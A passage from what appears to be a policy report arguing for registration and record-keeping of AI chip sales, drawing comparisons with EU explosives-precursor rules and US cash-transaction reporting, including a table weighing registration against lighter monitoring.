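Businesses and licensed members of the public must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours of noticing them. If chip owners had the same duty, an owner who had secretly sold a server would find it harder to claim it had been stolen when an inspector came months later. Prompt reports would also let the police start looking for missing servers sooner.

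The EU's 2013 rules allowed a country to let people buy some of the restricted chemicals without a licence if the seller recorded the buyer's identity. The 2019 regulation removed this option. That makes sense for explosives, because one purchase may be enough for a bomb, and a record may only help the police find the bomber afterwards. This is a much weaker argument against recording chip sales, because an undeclared cluster can take months or years to train a dangerous model, and officials can act on the record in the meantime.

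EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* gives 2 February 2026 as the deadline under the article requiring the Commission to evaluate the rules, and lists no expiry date. There is much less public evidence on the rules' results than on those of the American bank reports, so the case for copying the rules rests mainly on their design.

### How chips differ from cash and chemicals

Some of the differences make registration more attractive for chips than for cash or chemicals, and others favour lighter monitoring.

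| Question | Cash and chemicals | AI chips | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does a record stay accurate? | Until someone spends the cash or uses the chemical | Often for years | Registration |
| Can an inspector identify the item? | Rarely; nobody tracks individual banknotes or bottles | Yes, by its number and, on some chips, a secret key | Registration |
| How large is the cost of a record? | High compared with a bottle of acetone | Tiny compared with a server | Registration |
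| Where can records begin? | At a bank counter or one of many shops | At a few manufacturers | Registration |
| How many buyers have harmless uses? | Nearly all | Nearly all | Lighter monitoring |
| Can one small purchase do great harm? | With some chemicals, yes | Very unlikely | Lighter monitoring |
| How well do sellers know their customers? | Cashiers serve many strangers | Specialist dealers handle fewer, larger orders | Lighter monitoring |

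The most important of these differences is probably that chips last for years. A shop's record of a chemical sale soon becomes useless for finding the chemical, because the buyer may have used it up. An inspector can still ask to see a server two years after its sale, and if it is missing, the owner has to explain where it went.

Manufacturers' records would also make chip monitoring rely less on buyers' honesty, whereas FinCEN has no independent count of the cash that banks should have reported.

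The widespread harmless use of chips is a good reason not to require a licence before every purchase, but a weaker reason not to keep records. Sellers have little reason to suspect anyone when nearly all buyers are innocent and the others can give the same explanations, so the investor's three distributors would have had nothing to report.
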